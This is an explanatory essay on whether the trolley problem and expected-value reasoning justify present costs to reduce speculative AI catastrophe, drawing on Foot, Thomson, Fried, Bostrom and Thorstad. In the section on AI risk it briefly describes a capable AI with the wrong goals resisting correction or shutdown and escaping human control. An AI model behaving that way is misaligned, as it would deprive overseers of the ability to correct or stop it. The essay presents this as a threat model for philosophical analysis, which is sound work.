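# The Trolley Problem and AI Risk: Can Speculative Catastrophes Justify Present Costs?

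## What is the trolley problem, and how is it applied to AI risk?

The trolley problem is a family of thought experiments about whether someone may kill one person, or let one person die, to save several others. Philosophers have debated it since 1967. Arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) now often have a similar structure. Some researchers and campaigners believe that a future AI system could kill everyone, and they ask governments and companies to accept losses today to make that less likely. Critics object to accepting real losses to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that may never happen.

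### The driver, the bystander and the footbridge

The trolley problem comes from a few lines in a paper about abortion, *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), by the British philosopher Philippa Foot. Foot imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only choose between two narrow tracks, one with five workmen on it and the other with one. The tram will kill anyone on the track he takes. She compared the driver with a judge who faces rioters holding five hostages. The rioters will kill the hostages unless the judge finds a culprit for some crime, and he can satisfy them only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Both cases exchange one life for five, yet most people would tell the driver to steer towards the one workman and would be appalled if the judge framed the innocent man. Hallvard Lillehammer notes in his introduction to *The Trolley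 Problem*, a Cambridge collection of essays, that the problem in its academic sense is this contrast between two cases rather than a single dilemma on a railway line.

Foot first considered the doctrine of double effect, a Catholic principle under which a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect even though he may not cause it intentionally. The driver foresees the workman's death but does not need it, whereas the judge needs his victim to die. She came to prefer a different explanation, that people have a negative duty not to injure others and a positive duty to help them, and that the negative duty is generally stricter. The driver will injure someone whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as he can. The judge would injure someone in order to help others. Foot thought the same distinction explained why doctors may refuse one patient a massive dose of a scarce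 drug when the same dose would save five others who each need a fifth of it, but may not kill a patient to make a serum from his body.

The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson challenged this account in *The Trolley Problem* (1985). In her version, the driver has fainted, and a bystander can turn the trolley by throwing a switch. He would let five people die by doing nothing, but he would kill one by throwing the switch. If killing one were always worse than letting five die, he would have to leave the switch alone, but Thomson thought he was permitted to throw it. She contrasted him with a surgeon who could save five patients by cutting up a healthy visitor for his organs, and a person on a footbridge who could stop the trolley by shoving a very heavy man into its path. Everybody she asked said that the surgeon must not operate and that the shove was wrong.

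Thomson thought it was too simple to say, following Kant, that the surgeon acts wrongly because he uses a person merely as a means. On that view, the cases differ because the surgeon needs the visitor's body to save his patients, while the bystander could save the five even if the side track were empty. Thomson described a side track that loops back towards the five, so that only the workman's body stops the trolley from reaching them. The bystander now needs the workman there, but Thomson still thought he may turn the trolley. She proposed that he may do so because he makes an existing threat fall on fewer people, by means that do not themselves infringe anyone's rights. The surgeon fails the first condition because he does not redirect his patients' organ failure at the visitor. Someone who pushes a person off the footbridge to stop the trolley fails the second.

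None of this is settled. Frances Kamm, in her lecture *Who Turned the Trolley?* (2013), recounts that by 2008 Thomson herself no longer believed that a bystander was permitted to turn the trolley. One of her reasons was that a bystander who would not give up his own life to save the five should not sacrifice somebody else's. Kamm defends Thomson's earlier view. She also explains that the cases look contrived because philosophers design them as scientists design experiments, so that one moral theory permits an act that a rival theory forbids. The same problem can be posed without a trolley, and Kamm suggests a flood or an unmanned missile that someone could turn from a large city towards a small country town.

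### The uncertain trolley

In all these cases the agent knows exactly who will die. Foot saw that this was artificial. In real life, she remarked, the man on the narrow track might find a foothold in the side of the tunnel and cling on. Her doubt concerned the one man. In the case of AI the doubt concerns the larger group, and a slightly different case brings this out:

*Diverting the trolley kills one person for certain. Not diverting it kills N people with probability p, and otherwise kills nobody.*

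The usual tool for such choices is expected value: the sum of the values of an option's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose that every life counts equally and that nothing counts except deaths. Diverting then costs one life. Not diverting costs p × N lives on average, because N people die with probability p and nobody dies with probability 1 − p. The rule is therefore to divert when

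p × N > 1, or equivalently when p > 1/N.

With five people on the main track, one should divert the trolley if the probability p that they are in danger is above one in five. At p = 0.1, leaving the switch alone leads to 0.5 expected deaths, fewer than the one death from diverting, so one should not divert. At p = 0.2, both options lead to one expected death. At p = 0.5, leaving the switch alone leads to 2.5 expected deaths, so one should divert, even though half the time the person on the side track will die when the five were in no danger. With a thousand people on the main track, a probability just above one in a thousand is enough to justify diverting.

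The calculation ignores what Foot and Thomson were trying to isolate, which is whether the agent kills the one person or lets him die, and whether the agent uses him to save the others. Some philosophers also doubt that cases with fixed outcomes can teach us much about risk.

### Putting AI on the track

The better-known application of the trolley problem to AI is the question of whom a self-driving car should hit when it cannot stop. Engineers and ethicists have long discussed this question, and *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) takes up their debate. In that debate the software takes the driver's place, whereas in the debate about catastrophe the AI is compared to the trolley.

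The fear rests on two claims. The first is that developers may, perhaps soon, build systems far better than people at the things that bring power, such as planning, persuasion and scientific research. The second is that such a system may pursue other goals at human expense unless developers manage to give it goals that closely match human values. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off, so a capable system with the wrong goals could resist correction. It would not need to be malicious or even alive to do so, and *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law paper, compares AI in this respect with a nuclear warhead and a runaway train. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes how likely a harmful event is from how bad it would be, which correspond to p and N in the uncertain trolley problem. It says that loss of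 human control could be as bad as extinction, while opinions on its probability vary.

A risk of this severity is called an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential. An older wording, which *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) repeats, refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life" instead of humanity. The two wordings are nearly equivalent for an asteroid, but may not be for AI. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, a forum essay in favour of faster development, points out that AI systems that destroyed humanity might build a civilisation of their own. That outcome would plainly be an existential catastrophe under the definition used here, but arguably not under the older one.

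The forum post *AI safety: the ultimate trolley problem* compares the trolley to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The main track leads to everyone's death, and the other leads to strong regulation under public pressure. The post then turns to a footbridge version and asks whether deliberately harming some people to bring about that regulation could ever be acceptable. Foot's judge and Thomson's surgeon cases both suggest that it could not. The case for regulating AI doesn't require a different answer, because a government can regulate AI without deliberately harming anyone.

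The side track represents the present costs, meaning what people give up or inflict now to lower a future risk. These costs come in three kinds.

- **Delayed benefits.** If AI would speed up medicine, slowing AI down means that some cures come too late for some patients.
- **Diverted attention and money.** AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) illustrates the worry with a hospital that loses out to concern about extinction. Within AI policy, a regulator's staff who spend their year on extinction scenarios cannot spend it on faulty hiring software. *A Sleight of Hand* objects to the reasoning itself, in which uncertain benefits to an unlimited number of future people outweigh concrete harms to people now.
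- **Harm or coercion.** Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic writers on AI, want states to enforce a global ban on advanced AI, on the computing infrastructure behind it and on research into better algorithms. Enforcement would mean stopping people who had not agreed to stop.

Only coercion closely resembles what happens to the lone workman in Foot's trolley case, because it means acting directly against the person harmed. A delayed cure or an unbuilt hospital leaves people in a danger they already faced.

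It is also unclear who stands at the switch. A company that builds a dangerous system resembles Foot's driver. If it continues and people die, it has killed them, so its duty not to injure applies to staying on the main track as well as to turning. A government that did not build the system is closer to Thomson's bystander, though it may have to use force against the company before it can intervene. So the company may have a clearer duty to stop than the government has to stop it, even if both accept the same estimate of p.

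### The same tracks, reversed

So far extinction has been on the main track. People who want AI to arrive sooner lay the tracks the other way round.

| | Those who want a pause | Those who want speed |
|---|---|---|
| If nobody touches the switch | Companies build an AI that may kill everyone | People go on dying of disease and old age |
| Diverting means | Halting or slowing AI development | Building advanced AI soon |
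| On the side track | Patients whose cures come late, and others who bear present costs | Everyone, if the AI escapes control |
| The loss that looks certain | The side track | The main track |

The philosopher Nick Bostrom states the reversal most directly in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Yudkowsky and Soares titled their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since 170,000 people already die every day and the rest of us will die eventually. In his view, every track has hazards, though the hazards differ.

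Reversing the two options does not change the expected-value comparison between one certain death and a risk of five. Suppose that leaving the switch alone now kills one person for certain, and throwing it kills five with probability p. At p = 0.1, throwing it causes 0.5 expected deaths instead of one, so throwing it is better. At p = 0.5, it causes 2.5, so leaving it alone is better.

For anyone who accepts Foot's or Thomson's distinctions, the labels matter a good deal. A pause would leave sick people with an illness that nobody gave them, while launching a dangerous AI to cure them would create a new threat. A closer parallel than the switch is a case Thomson borrowed from Foot, in which a hospital can save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but doing so releases lethal fumes into the room of a sixth. Thomson thought this clearly wrong, because the fumes are a new threat rather than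 the old one redirected. The comparison is imperfect, since the AI might never cause harm, and if it did, it would also harm the people it was meant to cure. Still, it suggests that those who want speed need a stronger justification than the reversed tracks imply.

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen writes that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and that deaths an AI would have prevented, had it been allowed to exist, are "a form of murder". He equates letting die with killing but doesn't argue for it. A better argument is that a state that bans AI research stops other people from helping, and blocking a rescuer is harder to excuse than failing to be one.

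The table's last row is also less certain than it looks. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* contrasts the concrete harms of delay with its speculative benefits, and puts the toll of a ten-year delay at nearly a billion deaths. At Bostrom's daily figure, about 620 million people would die from all causes in ten years. More importantly, delay would cause those deaths only if an earlier AI would have prevented them, which is a forecast about future technology, just as extinction is. The essay also observes that an AI powerful enough to destroy humanity would be powerful enough to cure a great many people.

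In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky grants that delay would cost lives if the technology were safe, but argues that superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, "kills exactly the same people". In Foot's trolley problem, the workmen on one track are different people from the workman on the other. Here, the patients who might die because of delay are also among those superintelligence would kill, along with their families, and Yudkowsky complains that nobody has asked any of them. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion based on the scale of what is at stake, arguing that the possible benefits could justify the risk only if the risk were negligible, for example below 0.001% per century.

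The trolley is one of several analogies in this debate, and most of these writers prefer another. Bostrom rejects a common comparison with Russian roulette and likens humanity to a patient considering a dangerous operation. Yudkowsky describes someone who dislikes living at high altitude and jumps off a cliff. *AI Safety: A Climb To Armageddon?* (2024) describes a rock climber who is certain to fall, so giving her chalk for a better grip only means she falls from higher up. This reverses the usual worry, because the precaution itself does the damage. Each analogy assumes something its opponents would dispute. The climber's fall is certain, the roulette player gains nothing by playing, and the patient, unlike the workman on the side track, can decide for himself.

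## Can a case with certain outcomes guide a choice under uncertainty?

The uncertain trolley replaces one of the known outcomes in Foot's and Thomson's cases with a probability, and it isn't clear that the lessons of those cases still apply. Some critics think hardly any do. If they are right, people who argue about AI by analogy with the trolley are relying on intuitions about a different kind of choice.

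### Fried's objection

Barbara Fried, a law professor at Stanford, has made the objection at length. Her target is nonconsequentialism, the family of views on which an act's results do not settle whether it is right. Fried (2012), in *What does matter?*, argues that philosophers of this kind have spent forty years refining their intuitions on cases with four unusual features:

- Everyone knows for certain what each choice will lead to.
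- The agent is an individual and not an institution.
- The possible victims are identifiable people close at hand.
- The decision comes up once, so nobody asks what would happen if the same principle governed a great many decisions.

The paper's subtitle recommends killing the trolley problem or letting it die. As Lillehammer points out, the name covers any schematic case in the paper where a few people choose among a few fixed outcomes, so the target is a whole way of doing moral philosophy, not just the puzzle about the driver and the judge.

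Fried argues that, outside crime, almost all harm comes from useful activities that put as yet unidentified people at some risk. Her example in Stanford Law School's profile of her work, *On Trolley Cars, Blame, and Other Diversions*, is driving. Someone who keeps to a limit of 55 miles an hour may still hit a cyclist. Lowering the limit to 45, 35 or 10 would progressively reduce the danger, but only a ban on driving would remove it. Legal philosophers usually reply that people need only drive without negligence. But she says that when they define negligence, they end up weighing the danger to others against the burden of avoiding it, which is the cost-benefit reasoning they had hoped to do without.

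A companion paper, *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, explains why principles built on known outcomes fail when outcomes are uncertain. Contractualists hold that people should follow principles that nobody could reasonably reject. If people must choose a rule about building bridges without knowing how it will turn out for them, each will want the rule with the best expected result for herself. In most cases that rule will also have the best expected total for everyone. But if each person can foresee her own fate, whoever is going to die on the building site will reject the rule. Almost every useful activity eventually kills somebody, so almost every rule will meet an objection, and the contractualist has to forbid nearly everything. Trolley cases give everybody this foresight, because the workman on the side track is already known to be the one who will die.

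Fried (2012), in *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts*, adds that imposing a risk and causing a harm are the same conduct seen at different times. She quotes Thomson's case of playing Russian roulette on someone without his knowledge. The gun has one bullet in six chambers and doesn't go off. Thomson did not find it obvious that she had infringed any of his rights. Fried thinks this is backwards, because a theory that judges acts only once their results are known cannot tell anyone how to act. Governments don't wait for harm before they act. They punish drunk drivers who hit nobody and make drug companies obtain approval before selling a drug. An act that caused human extinction could only be judged in advance, because nobody would be left to judge it afterwards.

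AI development has most of the features that Fried says the trolley lacks. Companies and governments make the decisions, they make them again with each new system, and nobody can say beforehand whom a small-scale failure would harm. The comparison is weaker for extinction, because the victims would be everyone alive.

Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of risk, also criticises moral theory for assuming known outcomes. The natural fix is to compare options by their expected value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Hansson is among those who doubt that any such method can do justice to rights and duties. Recklessness is one reason someone might doubt it. Suppose A recklessly endangers B, who escapes unhurt. A believer in rights may say that A still wronged B. If so, the value of what happened depends partly on what might have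 happened, which the standard calculation cannot take into account.

Few philosophers have accepted the suggestion to abandon trolley cases. Peter Vallentyne, reviewing Fried's book *Facing Up to Scarcity*, agrees that artificially simple cases justify very little by themselves, but says that almost no moral philosopher believes otherwise. Judgements about real cases can also be manipulated and are hard to generalise, while a simple case lets a theorist change one thing at a time. He recommends consulting more kinds of cases, real and invented, along with general principles. This is a good reason to keep trolley cases, but it doesn't supply the principle about risk that Fried says is missing.

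### The two skiers

Fried's complaint is strongest against absolute prohibitions, such as some philosophers' view that one must never kill an innocent person, whatever the consequences. If this ban covers the lone workman, it forbids diverting the trolley however large p and N are, since diverting it is certain to kill him. It is much less clear what the ban implies for an act that will only probably kill an innocent person. Huemer (2010) sets out three options in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*.

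An absolutist might forbid any act with any chance of killing an innocent person. Nearly every act carries some chance of this, including driving a friend to the airport, so the ban would rule out nearly everything. If he forbids only acts that are certain to kill, the ban will hardly ever apply. The remaining option is a probability threshold t, above which the act is forbidden regardless of the benefits and below which the benefits may justify it.

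Frank Jackson and Michael Smith devised a case in 2006 to show that thresholds give inconsistent verdicts. Two skiers are heading down a mountain along different paths, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people. You can stop a skier only by shooting him dead. Under your moral theory, you must kill a skier who means to cause the deaths, but you are absolutely forbidden to kill an innocent one, who doesn't know he will cause them. You can't tell whether either man is innocent. Each is innocent with the same probability p, independently of the other.

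Say that the threshold is 10% and that p is 8%. You may shoot the first skier, because 8% is below the threshold, and you may shoot the second for the same reason. But the probability that at least one of them is innocent is

1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p² = 15.36%,

which is above the threshold. So you may shoot each of them, but you may not shoot both. An absolutist could answer that only single shots count. Jackson and Smith then suppose that you are a good enough marksman to kill both men with one bullet. That would be a single act with a 15.36% risk, and it would be odd if the morality of killing two people depended on how much ammunition you used.

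Huemer finds the same problem in criminal courts. If courts convict only when they are 99% sure of guilt, about ten of every thousand people they convict will be innocent, and the chance that all thousand are guilty is less than one in 20,000. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to knowingly punish the innocent may accept each verdict and still have to condemn the court system. AI releases could raise a similar problem. If each new model carried an independent 1% chance of catastrophe, a company with a 10% risk limit could release any one of them, but releasing eleven would carry a risk of about 10.5%.

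The encyclopedia reports a reply from Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch, who suggest applying the threshold to each possible victim separately. Neither skier faces more than an 8% risk of being wrongly killed, so neither has a complaint, and you may shoot both. The difficulty returns when several acts endanger the same person. Huemer also objects that this rule permits exposing many people to a risk just under the threshold but forbids exposing one person to a risk just over it. A 10% threshold, for example, would permit exposing a hundred people to a 9% risk of death each, which means nine expected deaths, but forbid exposing one person to an 11% risk.

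A threshold for each individual's risk gives the same answer whether an AI system threatens one person or eight billion, which is a serious defect for judging AI. If a system has a 1% chance of killing everyone, each person's risk is 1%, the same as if the system had a 1% chance of killing only that person.

Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, offers a different defence, which begins by explaining where a threshold might come from. He relies on stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Suppose you have a ticket for a big game and vaguely recall promising to help your friend Petunia paint her house this afternoon. For an absolutist, keeping a promise is the best result and breaking one is the worst. If you had promised nothing, both options fall between these,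 with going to the game slightly better than painting.

If the chance that you promised is exactly one half, painting dominates. Both options have a 50% chance of turning out at least as well as a game with no promise broken, but painting's best result is better than the game's, and its worst result is less bad. If the chance is 49%, painting no longer dominates, because the game is slightly more likely to turn out at least as well as a game with no promise broken. The threshold in the simplest cases is therefore one half. Tarsney concedes that this looks far too lenient for grave matters, since no judge should feel free to sentence someone who has a 49% chance of being innocent. He treats one half as the most lenient threshold an absolutist could adopt, and leaves room for stricter ones.

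In the skiers case, Tarsney judges every choice separately and denies that a series of choices has a risk of its own. Even with one bullet you make two choices, since you could have spared either man. But if you can only shoot both or neither, you make one choice, and its 15.36% risk exceeds a 10% threshold, so you may not shoot. You may therefore kill both men with one bullet only if you could also have shot them separately, a result that Tarsney himself calls extremely counterintuitive. His rule is also a poor guide for a regulator, who has to care about the total risk from all the models that companies release.

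The inconsistency disappears if the ban has a large but finite weight. Suppose that killing an innocent person is a thousand times as bad as letting one die. Shooting one skier saves ten people and kills p innocent people on average, so you should shoot if 10 > 1,000p, that is, if p is below 1%. Shooting both saves twenty and kills 2p innocent people on average, so the threshold is still 1%.

The same weight changes the rule for the uncertain trolley from p × N > 1 to p × N > 1,000. No probability is high enough when N is five, but the weight makes little difference when N is eight billion, because any p above one in eight million is enough. Someone who wants the ban to hold even then can put a ceiling on the value of saving lives. In the encyclopedia's example, saving any number of people is worth at most 100, while killing an innocent person counts as −1,000. Killing one person for certain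 is then never justified, but an almost 10% risk of killing him could be if it saved enough people.

### What engineers learned from self-driving cars

People who design automated vehicles have already had a version of this argument. In *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, the engineer Noah Goodall argued for replacing trolley problems with risk management. A car rarely has to choose between two certain deaths, but it constantly has to make choices such as how hard to brake near a crossing when a pedestrian might step into the road. The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids went further, arguing that reasoning about risk is categorically different from reasoning about known facts.

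Keeling (2019) defends the use of trolley cases in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*. He argues that an unrealistic moral case can show which features of an act matter, and compares such cases to the ideal gas law. The law predicts fairly well how real gases behave, although no real gas consists of particles that take up no space and collide without losing energy. Keeling's argument therefore doesn't depend on whether trolley dilemmas could really happen, as some other defenders say they could. One of their examples goes back to Goodall himself. A bus swerves towards an automated car on a two-lane bridge, and the car can hit either the bus or the side of the bridge.

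Keeling disputes other researchers' claim that the main safety goal for any driver is to avoid harm. If a motorcyclist were skidding towards a crowd on the pavement, an automated car could brake and let him hit them, or accelerate into him, killing him and saving the crowd. If only the amount of harm mattered, the car would have to run him down. Keeling thinks the car is permitted to brake, and concludes that the difference between doing harm and allowing it matters too.

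Keeling replies to the objection about risk that a risky decision depends on how good or bad each possible outcome is and how likely it is. Trolley cases are meant to help us value the outcomes, not estimate their probabilities, and nobody can work out an expected value before deciding what is valuable. Some philosophers have tried to turn their answers to trolley cases into software. Keeling agrees with critics that cars cannot work this way, partly because a car doesn't know for certain how many people a collision will involve. He wants designers to draw on the principles instead.

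This division of labour is sensible, but it assumes that the value of an outcome does not depend on its probability, which Hansson's allies would reject. If recklessly endangering someone wrongs him even when he escapes injury, a theorist has to know the risk before he can value the outcome. In an essay that Lillehammer summarises, Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless try to meet this difficulty by treating exposure to risk as itself a kind of harm. On their view, innocent people have a right against such exposure, though other considerations can override it. They then argue for a version of double effect that covers probabilities, so that Foot's question about how an agent brings a harm about still matters when the harm is only likely.

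Keeling's reply helps with one part of the uncertain trolley case, the threshold in p × N > 1. The contrast between the switch and the footbridge is evidence that some ways of killing one person are harder to justify than others, and so that the 1 should sometimes be a larger number. The contrast doesn't show how much larger, and it doesn't help us estimate p.

Following philosophers, psychologists usually ask whether it is permissible to kill one person for certain in order to save five for certain. *Trolley Problems Reimagined*, by Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues, argues that traditional tests have oversimplified how people judge. It examines how judgements respond to the ratio of lives and to risk, which the usual design cannot separate. A certain death and a 10% chance of ten deaths have the same expected toll, and someone who treats them differently may care about certainty, about numbers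 or about both. A survey showing that most people would pull the switch to save five is therefore weak evidence that they would pull it for a 10% chance of saving fifty, even though the expected number saved is the same.

### Roulette and the airliner

Two other comparisons include uncertainty. People who think AI companies are risking everyone's lives compare them to players of Russian roulette, or ask whether anyone would board an airliner with a 10% chance of crashing. Most people would refuse to do either.

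Their refusal depends on what they give up by refusing, as well as on the odds. Someone who declines to play roulette loses nothing, and someone who stays off the plane loses only a trip. If the airport were on fire, a 10% chance of crashing might look acceptable. The trolley problem has the opposite bias, because doing nothing also kills people. Bostrom objects to the roulette analogy because he thinks staying as we are is dangerous too.

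The cases also differ in consent. Someone who plays ordinary Russian roulette has agreed to the game, and an airline passenger has at least bought a ticket. The victim in Thomson's version of roulette doesn't know that anyone is pointing a gun at him. Most people are in that victim's position with respect to AI, though the companies building it are putting themselves at risk too.

Repetition makes both gambles much worse. Someone who spins the cylinder before each shot is more likely than not to be dead after four. An airliner with a 10% chance of crashing on each flight is more likely than not to crash within seven. AI developers could likewise take their risk many times, even though a catastrophe that killed everyone could happen only once. The 10% figure also needs evidence. Engineers can estimate a real airliner's risk from tests and the record of earlier flights, but no such record exists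 for superintelligence.

| | Trolley | Russian roulette | Airliner with a 10% chance of crashing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known odds | The result on each track is certain | One in six, from the design of the gun | 10% by assumption; for a real aircraft, an estimate from tests and past flights |
| Alternative to acting | Five people die | Put the gun down and lose nothing | Stay on the ground and miss the trip |
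| Consent | The workman has not agreed | The player has agreed; Thomson's victim has not | Passengers choose to board, but agree to the risk only if they know of it |
| Repetition | One decision | Death more likely than not by the fourth shot | A crash more likely than not by the seventh flight |

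## How can a small chance of catastrophe outweigh a certain cost?

If all 8 billion people alive today are on the main track, the rule for the uncertain trolley, p × N > 1, justifies one certain death at any probability above one in 8 billion. Some philosophers also count everyone who would live later if humanity survived, which makes N vastly larger.

### From 8,000 deaths to 10 billion

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, works through both versions. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, supposes that releasing a new AI model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. On average the release then kills

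8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000 people,

which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". The average hides the fact that the release will almost certainly kill nobody. If a million planets like ours each took the gamble, about one of them would lose all 8 billion people and the rest would be fine. Expected value treats the gamble as exactly as bad as a product that is certain to kill 8,000.

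Extinction would also mean that no later generations existed. The philosopher Derek Parfit pressed this point in 1984 by comparing a war that kills 99% of humanity with a war that kills everybody. He thought extinction would be many times worse, although billions die either way. To put a number on the lives at stake, Nick Bostrom supposed in 2013 that a billion people at a time could live on Earth for another billion years, each for a century:

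10⁹ people × 10⁹ years ÷ 100 years per life = 10¹⁶ lives.

He calls this conservative, because it leaves out space settlement and digital minds. Häggström puts it in place of today's population and gets

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10¹⁰, or 10 billion lives.

By this count, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is a greater expected loss than a plague that is certain to kill 7 billion people but leaves the survivors able to rebuild.

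Such calculations are central to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are a main concern, or the main concern, in deciding what to do now. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend a strong version. They hold that in the most important decisions people face today, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good then than in the near term. Someone can believe that future people matter a great deal without believing that their interests outweigh everything else.

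### Why Bostrom puts safety before speed

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with an apparent argument for haste. The Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If 10 billion people could live around each star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time. Every century of delay in settling it would then forgo that many lives, or more than ten trillion a second.

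Bostrom nevertheless concludes that safety matters more. Nothing people do now is likely to bring space settlement forward by more than years or decades, whereas galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity has a billion good years ahead of it, one percentage point of extinction risk means an expected loss of 10 million years, so removing that risk would be worth a delay of the same length. Bostrom therefore advises utilitarians, who want the largest total of well-being, to minimise existential risk. Someone who cares only about people who already exist would have to balance safety against speed, because those people will die of old age if the technology comes too late.

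Ten years later he applied the same reasoning to a far smaller reduction, claiming that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. The arithmetic is right, since a millionth of a percentage point is 10⁻⁸ and 10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸, or 100 million lives. For comparison, the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2021 that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save someone from dying of malaria. Even if that price held for any number of people, saving 100 million would cost $500 billion.

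The argument depends on several premises as well as the multiplication. Future lives have to count, including those of people who will never exist if the catastrophe happens. If they don't count, the expected loss returns to 8,000 deaths. Those lives also have to be worth living, which Bostrom considers a modest assumption about a civilisation advanced enough to settle other stars.

The argument also requires that value adds up, so that twice as many good lives are twice as good, and that coming later doesn't make a life count for much less. Bostrom says his conclusion could survive some discounting of the future. But a constant annual rate would have to be tiny, because at 1% a year, a billion years of steady value are worth only about as much as 100 undiscounted years.

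Finally, the reduction in risk has to last. If humanity survives one disaster but goes extinct in another a century later, avoiding the first added only a hundred years instead of a billion.

### Thorstad's reply

The philosopher David Thorstad grants the ethical premises for the sake of argument but disputes the assumption that safety would last. In *High risk, low reward*, he starts from a simple model that he credits to Toby Ord, a philosopher who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six.

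Suppose that each century of human life has value v and carries the same risk r of extinction. Humanity gains this century's value only if it survives the century, which has probability 1 − r. It gains the next century's value with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries of human life. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

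Now suppose that somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks as they were. The probability of surviving this century rises by fr. Surviving it secures this century's value and the expected value of everything afterwards, which together come to

v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r.

The gain is therefore fr × v/r = fv.

The risk r has cancelled out. When r is high, cutting it by a given fraction is more likely to save humanity, but the future it saves is shorter. Halving the risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk is 20%, 2% or one in a million. Eliminating all of this century's risk is worth only v, the value of everybody's life for a century. That is a great deal by ordinary standards, but far less than Bostrom's figures.

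In this model, each percentage point of risk reduction is worth less if the risk stays high. Cutting the risk by an amount d gains dv/r, which shrinks as r grows. If r is 0.2%, a cut of a tenth of a percentage point is worth half a century, but if r is 20%, the same cut is worth only a two-hundredth of a century. This is surprising because people usually cite a high risk of extinction as a reason to care more about preventing it.

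In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) applies the model to Bostrom's billion people on Earth. The table uses his estimates of future lives to recalculate the loss from a one-in-a-million chance of extinction.

| Risk in every century | Expected future lives | Expected loss from a one-in-a-million chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| None for a billion years | 10¹⁶ | 10 billion lives |
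| 0.1% | about 10¹² | about 1 million |
| 1% | about 10¹¹ | about 100,000 |
| 20% | 4 × 10⁹ | 4,000 |

If the risk is 20% in every century, the loss is smaller than the 8,000 deaths Häggström calculated for people alive today, partly because only a billion people are alive at a time in Bostrom's scenario.

Thorstad also argues that Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point is larger than it sounds, because it refers to the total risk over a billion years, or ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, the risk in each century must be below about two in a million. That is roughly 100,000 times lower than 20%, and people alive now have little control over most of those centuries.

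Thorstad tries to defend the argument by supposing that each century is more valuable than the last. If value grows linearly, so that the tenth century is worth ten times as much as the first, the gain from cutting this century's risk rises from fv to fv/r, where f is the fraction of the risk removed, v is the value of this century, and r is the risk per century. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is then worth half a century at today's value. If value grows with the square of time, the same cut is worth 4.5 centuries. He also supposes that an act today could lower the risk in every future century. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth in every century would be worth five-ninths of a century, and cutting it by nine-tenths would be worth 45 centuries.

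The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, replies that very advanced technology might create an immense amount of well-being in a short time, so humanity could have an enormously valuable future even if it were doomed to end fairly soon. This is possible, but the argument then depends less on how long humanity lasts and more on a guess about how much value a single century could hold.

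The number of future people could also be much smaller than Bostrom assumes. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born, even without a catastrophe. In the discussion that followed *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* (Mathers, 2025), Ryan Greenblatt answered that low fertility is unlikely to last, since families that have more children will make up more of each generation, and that future people may want to create vast numbers of digital minds. Thorstad notes that fertility is falling quickly even in the groups where it is highest. A projection over thousands of years is weak evidence either way, but it does show that the number could be lower than 10¹⁶.

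### The time of perils

The results of Thorstad's model depend mostly on the assumption that risk stays constant, which many people who worry about extinction reject. They think humanity is in what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a time of perils, when people have technology powerful enough to destroy themselves but have not yet learned to control it. They expect the risk to fall to almost nothing if humanity survives this period.

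Thorstad works out what this would change. Let the dangerous period last T centuries with risk r in each, and let the risk then drop permanently to s. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f gains

fv[1 − (1 − r)ᵀ] + fr(1 − r)ᵀ⁻¹ × v(1 − s)/s.

Everything before the plus sign concerns the dangerous centuries, and it never exceeds fv. The rest concerns the safe future. It multiplies the extra chance of surviving this century, fr, by the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries and by the value of the safety that follows. With a 20% risk during the perils, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth the following number of centuries:

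| Later risk per century | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
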